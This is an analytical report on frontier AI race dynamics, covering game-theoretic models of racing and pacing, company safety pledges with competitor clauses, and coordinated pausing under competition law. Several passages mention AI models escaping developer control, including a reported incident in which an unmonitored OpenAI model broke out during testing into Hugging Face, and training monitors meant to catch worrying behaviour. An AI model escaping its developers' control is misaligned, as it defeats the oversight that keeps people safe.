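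A leader whose rival is racing will slow down only if the hazard is even higher. Racing instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 a year, to the growth of the leader's own profit. If the hazard is above 0.25, the leader prefers to pace for a while, even though the rival never will. Racing in every position is then no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that was ahead would switch to pacing.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years if both race | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Strategies that are equilibria |
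|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 10 | 6.67 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 78% | 5 | 6.67 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 95% | 2.86 | 6.67 | Only pacing |

Between 0.10 and 0.25 the firms are in something like the assurance game, where both prefer the pacing equilibrium but neither can reach it alone. The range exists because of β. When both firms race, each takes profit from the other and much of the gain cancels out, whereas a firm that races alone keeps the whole gain. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.05 and the upper one would stay at 0.25. Fiercer rivalry can therefore make an agreement more valuable without making it easier for either firm to stop racing on its own.

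Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs and raises the threshold more quickly, so the firms give up less growth by pacing. At a hazard of 0.15, however, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs only to 0.08 and 0.20, and both equilibria remain. Pacing would leave the firms better off than before, but each would still want to race if it expected the other to. Racing in every position stops being an equilibrium only when *g* passes 0.7. Even then, two level firms can stay trapped in a weaker sense, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

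In the middle range, funding safety research may not be enough to slow the race. Firms also need a reason to expect each other to hold back. An announcement might be enough, since the model has no penalty for changing course together, but the theory doesn't explain how firms that are already racing would come to believe it.

### Cooperation that is still dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms can profit more from taking turns than from pacing when the hazard is in the middle range and α is greater than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. One firm races above the threshold while the other stands still, and later they swap. Each firm accepts the wait because its own turn will come and because breaking the schedule would trigger permanent racing.

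The example meets these conditions at a hazard of 0.15. A firm's profit grows at 50 percent a year during its turn, which more than makes up for the 25 percent discount and the hazard. Each firm's expected payoff is more than 20, three times what it gets from pacing. The result depends heavily on profits being able to grow this fast indefinitely, and real markets are finite. But it shows that an agreement can be stable, voluntary and good for both firms while repeatedly exposing everyone to disaster.

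*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also sets an upper limit on how likely a disaster can be in any equilibrium, including one with elaborate threats and rewards. If a firm pauses, its rival has reason to return to safety, because the rival would still lose everything in a disaster. This protects the firm that paused, so each firm can count on some minimum payoff. If an equilibrium were so dangerous that the firms' average payoff fell below this minimum, it could not last, because at least one firm would do better by pausing.

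The ceiling applies only if the discount rate is above α, safety moves at more than half of full speed, and the firms start level at the threshold. The example fails the first two conditions. It would meet them with a discount rate and a *g* of 0.6, but at a hazard of 0.15 the ceiling would then equal the risk of nonstop racing and rule nothing out. The ceiling is better evidence that fear of disaster limits recklessness to some degree than of how low that limit is.

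### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress as it happens. In practice, developers use AI systems internally before releasing them, and competitors may learn little in the meantime. The model represents this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the developer deploys it, which is also when it starts to earn money and cause danger.

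A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore race for the whole lag before anyone responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which the rival cannot close while the firm keeps racing, because both have the same top speed. At a hazard of 0.15 in the example, secret racing is worth 20 − 15*e*^(−0.05*L*), where *L* is the lag in years. With a one-year lag, it is worth 5.73, less than the 6.67 from pacing. With a three-year lag, it is worth 7.09, so the agreement fails.

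The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on how dangerous racing is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that permits pacing | Longest lead a leader at the threshold will give up (no lag) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | None |
| 0.11 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any | Any |

Secrecy is most harmful when the case for pacing is weak, as at 0.11. With no lag, the firms can sustain pacing whenever it leaves them at least as well off as racing. With a long lag, that is no longer enough, and the firms face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can therefore gain by revealing their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, so that rivals can trust them.

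In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities could make the race more dangerous, but teams chose only once. In the 2026 model, firms keep an agreement because their rivals would respond if they broke it, and a firm cannot respond to progress it has not seen. Information about rivals' capabilities may therefore be essential once teams have an agreement, even if it is harmful without one.

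The assumption that danger begins only at deployment is questionable, because an internal model could escape control or be stolen before any customer uses it. A firm that cheated would then face some of the risk before it earned anything, which makes cheating less attractive, but everyone else would also face that risk before they could respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar problem between two countries. In the model, restraint lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The less time they have, the more monitoring they need to deter cheating, and the more it costs. In the model's calibration, an agreement needs a response time of at least about 6.9 months. With less time, deterrence would require more monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for.

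### If stopping were permanent

A month earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied firms that can only stop for good, perhaps because they could not easily rebuild their teams and computing infrastructure. In that model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competing firms will develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with their technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. The two limits are then about 1.9 and 3.5 years of development.

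The upper limit weakens when firms notice only after a delay that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind and still faces the danger until its rival notices, so each waits for the other to stop first. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. If the delay is short enough, and a further condition on profits holds, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopped, though they overshoot the limit by an amount comparable to the average delay.

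Faster news isn't always helpful, though. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other moderately, stopping at once and racing forever can both be equilibria. With moderate trust, a somewhat shorter delay in the news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A much shorter delay restores that equilibrium.

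Comparing the two models suggests that temporary slowdowns are easier to agree on than permanent stops. Suppose safety research has almost stalled (*g* is close to 0) and the hazard is 0.3. A firm whose rival had stopped permanently would carry on, because its profit would grow at 50 percent a year and the rival could no longer retaliate. A rival that had only slowed down could start racing again, and that threat is enough to keep both firms at the threshold when the hazard is about 0.2 or higher.

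### More than two firms

Two firms can watch each other and know whom to blame. With more firms, any one that goes past the threshold puts all the others at risk, so each firm has to expect all the others to pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in their stopping model also holds for more firms if each firm sees immediately when another stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not extend its results to more than two firms.

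*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories during a period when AI increasingly does AI research. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, the laboratories devote 50 percent to this research and the period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06 percent, extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

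A common rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards over the whole period, by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of at least 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 because the delay would reduce its chances of winning the commercial prize. These figures assume that a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 25 percent, a racing laboratory would require a reduction of only 0.017.

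If one of the three firms adopted the 0.06 percent share alone, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. This seems less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about the rivals of a firm that commits to caution.

The number of firms may affect whether rivals respond to a slowdown by slowing too. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of two laboratories slows slightly, the other always does the same. With three laboratories, a rival slows only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each laboratory has at stake regardless of who wins. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that stake, and below that threshold the rivals speed up. A model with two firms may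 therefore overstate how readily rivals slow down in response to each other.

These laboratories, however, choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't retaliate. Three firms using the Fudenberg–Koh strategies might still cooperate. The laboratories' failure to do so shows how much cooperation depends on each firm being able to see and respond to what the others do.

### Disasters, safety research and newcomers

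The cutoffs also depend on the assumption that a disaster would end both firms' profits. If it only halved them and development then went on, a hazard of 0.15 would affect the firms' decisions as much as one of 0.075, which is below 0.10, so they would race. A disaster that ruined only the firm responsible would deter its rival even less. Firms might therefore race through a long series of serious but survivable accidents, because the model gives reason to expect restraint only when a disaster would put them all out of business.

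Like the LessWrong essay, the model assumes that both sides agree about the danger. It also assumes they agree on where the threshold is, although real developers have no accepted measure of how much capability is safe.

Developers do much of the safety research themselves. If they could raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing would be worth 7.69 to each of them instead of 6.67. But both firms share the same threshold, so a firm that paid for the research would also benefit a rival that paid nothing, and both might spend too little. Letting firms choose their safety spending would therefore make the model more realistic, but wouldn't necessarily make its conclusions more hopeful.

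Better safety research can also make firms bolder, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent. They raise it to 61 percent instead, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. In the Fudenberg–Koh model, by contrast, faster safety progress favors pacing because it narrows the difference in growth between racing and pacing.

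Pacing also helps newcomers catch up, which the model leaves out. A company two years behind two racing firms would never catch them if all three had the same top speed. If the two leaders paced at half speed, it would draw level in four years and take some of their profits, and they would have to bring it into the agreement. Incumbents that expect this have less to gain from pacing. If followers can copy a leader's methods quickly, as Arbel and Tokson think, newcomers would catch up sooner. But quick copying would also shrink the lead a firm could gain by secretly speeding up, which could make firms inside the agreement less tempted to cheat.

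## Company safety pledges since 2023 and their exceptions for competitors

In the Fudenberg–Koh model, two racing firms may both prefer to slow down together, but each needs a reason to believe the other will slow down. Since 2023, frontier developers have tried to provide such reasons through public promises, some made jointly to governments and others in their own safety frameworks. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax or reconsider its safeguards if a rival lacks them.

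### The White House and Seoul commitments

Frontier developers had made two main joint pledges before the White House accord of September 2026. The first came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

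The companies made eight commitments. They would have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who reported vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

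The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. Read literally, it did not cover a new model from a company behind the leaders if that model only equaled GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

The second pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on May 21, 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The signatories came from more countries than those of the first pledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral, G42, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai alongside the large American companies. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

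The Seoul signatories promised more than the White House signatories had. They pledged to set thresholds for acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Those that had not yet published a safety framework pledged to do so before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors, but each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them to keep up with a rival.

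A company that broke either pledge faced no formal penalty, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. The main sanction was embarrassment, which depended on someone noticing the breach.

### How well the companies complied

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator.

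OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average was 53 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Much of the low average is therefore due to companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, which are not competing to build the most capable models.

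Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, while the other five averaged a little over half. A company that scored zero may still have had strong security, since it may have had good reasons to keep its defenses secret and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. But this secrecy makes it hard for competitors, as well as researchers, to tell whether the company is being careful.

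The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed anyone's behavior, because a company earned the same point for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of compliance, and that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a survey that companies could choose to answer. These are some of the grades, on the American scale from A+ to F:

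| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) both signed the Seoul commitments. More than a year after the deadline for publishing a framework, the reviewers gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D- in that category.

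The grades are expert opinions, and the institute that collected them takes sides in the debate. In November 2026, it criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But its reviewers had ranked Anthropic first in July.

The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments built a durable replacement.

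Companies have also missed deadlines and released models before publishing safety reports on them. xAI had only a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In the meantime, the public was already using the model, and competitors had to guess how carefully Google had tested it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

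### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

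Anthropic hoped that its safety policy would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously and that competitors would copy it. Anthropic (2026) reported partial success. In May 2025 the company had activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks content about chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

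Anthropic had meanwhile loosened several details. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard for that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Each change had a plausible technical reason but also made the policy easier to comply with.

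In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. The first of its three reasons was that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing didn't show that they were clearly dangerous. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

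Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety, and it doubted that any company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report's assessment that the strongest standard of protection for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

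In the new text, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise in anticipation of a conflict with competitors.

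Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. However, a footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Few readers would have noticed this exception, but it makes it slightly too strong to describe the old policy as independent of what competitors did.

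### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company still listed it as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, an outside expert must review the full report.

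Other promises are goals that the company both sets and grades itself. For example, Anthropic aimed to be as effective at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward program combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported meeting this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company may change its goals, although it says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot meet it.

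The stronger promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on competitors, and they apply to models capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
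| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the case that race models mostly describe. If Anthropic is only slightly ahead or behind and one close competitor is careless, no row of the table requires Anthropic to delay. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker promise.

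Anthropic can also justify continuing by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that competitors already create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the exception harder to use quietly, but everyone who decides is still part of Anthropic's own governance structure.

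### The other companies' frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

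The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, because it gives the other company a chance to dispute the accusation or correct the problem. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is less reassuring. If every company's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and one rival dropped to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still keep this promise. The condition on overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself would judge the risk.

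In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which it had written in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it classified a model as having critical cyberattack capabilities for the first time (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). It had also voluntarily introduced a requirement that software monitor the training of its most capable models. The software aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and adds about 20 percent to the computing power required.

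Google DeepMind's condition was broader than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. It could therefore cite a general lack of similar safeguards, while OpenAI could invoke its clause only after a rival did something dangerous.

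Meta built a similar exception into its definition of danger. Its February 2025 framework required it to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model might no longer "uniquely" enable it, and the duty to stop would not apply. This wording is less conspicuous than an explicit competitor clause but can have the same effect.

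xAI's framework of August 2025 set some numerical limits. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider could in principle check such a promise, which is harder with Anthropic's requirement of a "strong argument". But a number is only as good as the test behind it, and a model that refuses test questions may still help a user who phrases the request differently.

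### How one departure can release the others

A competitor clause is a conditional strategy, meaning that what the company does depends on what its rivals do. Suppose companies A, B and C all follow the same safety standard. B will follow it as long as both of its rivals do, and C as long as at least one does. A then drops the standard, perhaps because its managers think the danger is exaggerated, so B drops it too. C would have kept the standard if A alone had dropped it, but now that neither rival follows it, C also drops it.

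If B had used C's rule, both would have stayed careful. Among three companies, the rule "I hold the standard while at least two others do" requires unanimity, so one departure frees the other two to drop the standard. Among four, the standard would survive one departure, because each remaining company would still have two careful rivals, but it would not survive a second. In general, if *n* companies each insist on *k* careful rivals, the standard survives up to *n* − *k* − 1 departures.

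A safety standard can be much more likely to collapse if each company requires all its rivals to follow it than if each requires only some of them to, even when departures are rare. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 percent chance of dropping the standard in a given year for its own reasons, independently of the others. If each stays only while both rivals do, the chance that the standard collapses within the year is 27 percent. If each needs only one rival to stay, the chance is 2.8 percent. With four companies that each need two rivals to stay, it is about 5 percent. Requiring every company to stay becomes riskier as the group grows, and with six companies the chance of collapse is 47 percent.

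A tolerant rule is believable only if the company would want to follow it when the time came. The earlier assurance game can be extended to three companies by adding payoffs for a company with one careful rival:

| Number of careful rivals | Payoff for being careful | Payoff for being fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 2.5 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

With these payoffs, once A has left, B gets 2 by staying careful and 2.5 by speeding up, so it would speed up even without a unanimity clause. All three companies end up with 2, including A, which had 4 before it left. If customers or insurers rewarded careful companies enough that a careful company with one careful rival got 3 instead of 2, B and C would both stay careful. A would then get 3, which is still less than the 4 it would have had by staying.

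A strict clause has the advantage that it can deter a company tempted to cheat, as the threat to race forever does in the Fudenberg–Koh model. Suppose that being fast against two careful rivals is worth 5 instead of 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If B and C tolerate one departure, A gains by leaving. If they respond by speeding up, A's payoff soon falls to 2, and it does better to stay. A tolerant clause is better when a company leaves by mistake or does not care about the consequences, because the threat has already failed and carrying it out only makes things worse.

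The published clauses are poorly suited to deterrence. OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, and rivals can't easily predict what it would count as a high-risk system or comparable safeguards. Two companies could also disagree in good faith about whether their safeguards were equally strong, and one might then lower its own in response to a lapse that never happened. A better clause would name the evidence that triggers it, limit the response to the safeguard in question, and state when the company would return to the old standard. Without a rule for returning, one company's temporary lapse can lower the standard permanently, since no company gains by being careful alone.

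Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards. This could help to raise standards, but if every developer made only this promise, each could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's separate promise to be careful when it has a clear lead would end the waiting only if some developer had a clear lead.

### When a lone pause is worth making

Supporters of competitor clauses argue, with some merit, that if one company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without regulation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. In the 2013 race model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a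 careful team that drops out protects nobody unless its withdrawal lets the leader take more care.

Whether the argument is right depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose three companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon. The group needs only one of them and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another, and the risk is still 10 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk, even though the three companies together created all of that risk by selling their models.

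Suppose the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, and three companies each have a model with an independent 10 percent chance of escaping. The chance of at least one escape is 27 percent. If one company withdraws its model, the chance falls to 19 percent, even if the other two do not withdraw theirs. So a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason for a company to have weak controls on its own models.

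OpenAI had a smaller accident of this kind in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke out during testing and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. No competitor had to be careless for this to happen, and monitoring might have caught it.

Critics object that a pledge that lapses under competition fails in the situation it was meant for, since a company with no serious rivals can be careful without a pledge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the industry of "moving goalposts", and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The game-theoretic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the critics some support. In it, a firm that binds itself to go slowly can persuade its rivals to hurry less. A firm that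 reserves the right to speed up does not give its rivals that reassurance.

Safety pledges without an explicit exception for competitors were not really binding. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, and the company withdrew it without needing outside approval. A promise that a company's board can vote to delete is also conditional, but its conditions are unwritten. An explicit exception at least lets competitors and the public see some of the conditions in advance. California's law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a precise and demanding clause would have some legal force, while a vague one mostly protects the company.

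Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a careful company can influence its rivals even without a binding promise. He calls this a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. Such influence could reduce what a company loses by being careful alone. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own company, and the practices that spread this way are likely to be ones that competitors can adopt without giving up much.

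The company safeguards that have held up so far seem to impose a limited burden. Anthropic found its ASL-3 protections manageable, and OpenAI accepted a 20 percent increase in computing for its monitoring. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

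Anthropic's policy did not require the six-week delay, which shows that a company can do more alone than it is willing to promise. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, and an open-ended pause could use up all of it.

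## Coordinated pausing and competition law

Anthropic's six-week delay would have lost it none of its lead if its rivals had stopped work for the same six weeks. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for frontier developers to arrange such joint stops, which they called coordinated pausing. Each company could then be cautious while losing much less ground to its rivals. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law (antitrust law in the United States).

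### From a failed test to a joint pause

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes coordinated pausing in five steps. Evaluators first test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers are then notified and pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, researchers analyze the capability and put safeguards in place. Developers resume work only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

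Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when it finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A needs two months to build a safeguard. If it pauses alone, its lead shrinks to one month, but if B pauses too, the lead stays at three.

B gives up a chance to catch up, and in return it can expect A to stop when one of B's models fails. This is a poor trade for a company that is usually behind, because the leader's models will normally be the first to show a new danger. B would still benefit from the lower risk of a disaster, but most of its pauses would be for failures in A's models.

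The effect of a pause also depends on which models count as similar. If only models that can already do the same dangerous thing count, B can keep working until its own model fails a test, and A loses its lead anyway. If any model of about the same size counts, B has to stop work on a model that has passed every test.

The scheme also gives developers reasons to manipulate the tests. A company that runs its own tests may make them less rigorous, since failing is expensive. It could also exaggerate a danger to stop its rivals at a convenient time, for instance when a late delivery of chips has already held up its own training. An independent tester would make both kinds of manipulation harder.

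### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. In voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and the public presses them to stop. In a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another to hire an outside tester, report failed tests and pause. In the shared-auditor version, each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells the other developers to pause when one model fails. In the last version, a law requires the pause.

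Felstead's summary does not list any penalties, so the last column of this table shows what each arrangement would make possible.

| Version | Who could detect a breach | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Employees, journalists and outside researchers | Reputation |
| Pausing agreement | The outside tester, if it has access during the pause | Damages to the other companies, and the end of their pause |
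| Shared auditor | The auditor, if it has access during the pause | Damages to the auditor, and public exposure |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines or a ban on the model |

A test shows only what a model can do on the day it is tested, so a tester that leaves after delivering its results cannot detect the most important breach, which is the developer continuing to train. The contract would have to give the tester continuing access, as an embedded evaluator has.

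The one large attempt at a voluntary pause came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that no developer paused. None could be confident that the others would pause too.

A contract could impose a much larger penalty than embarrassment. In principle, companies could agree on damages above the $125 million that was enough to make mutual care stable in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that broke the pact could defend itself by arguing that the pact violated competition law.

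Commitments made through a shared auditor may also be hard to enforce in court. A rival that kept its word might have no contract with the violator to sue on, and the auditor would have few losses to claim for. The main penalty might be that the auditor would tell everyone about the violation and the others would resume work.

### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually belong to this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

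Felstead thinks a pausing agreement is at considerable risk of being treated as *per se* illegal, because the companies would be agreeing to develop and supply less. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. A company that pauses because a law requires it to does not violate the Sherman Act.

The shared auditor falls somewhere between these. The companies would have no contract with one another, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests could help the companies argue for the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied that rule to college sports in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams have to agree on some restrictions before they can play. The comparison is not very close, because a company can build and sell an AI model without agreeing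 on anything with its rivals.

It is hard to design a coordinated pause that avoids the legal risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also prove that the companies have an agreement. A vaguer pact might be easier to defend in court, but it would give a rival less reason to stop.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a leading project and start assisting it could conflict with the same law. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but to assist the other project it would presumably need that project's consent, and the charter says the two would work out the details in an agreement. Felstead concludes that such an agreement might count as an illegal restriction of output. The promise to assist is therefore the part most exposed to a lawsuit, though it would also reassure a rival most.

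### Whether safety is a defense

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition in its own market was too dangerous.

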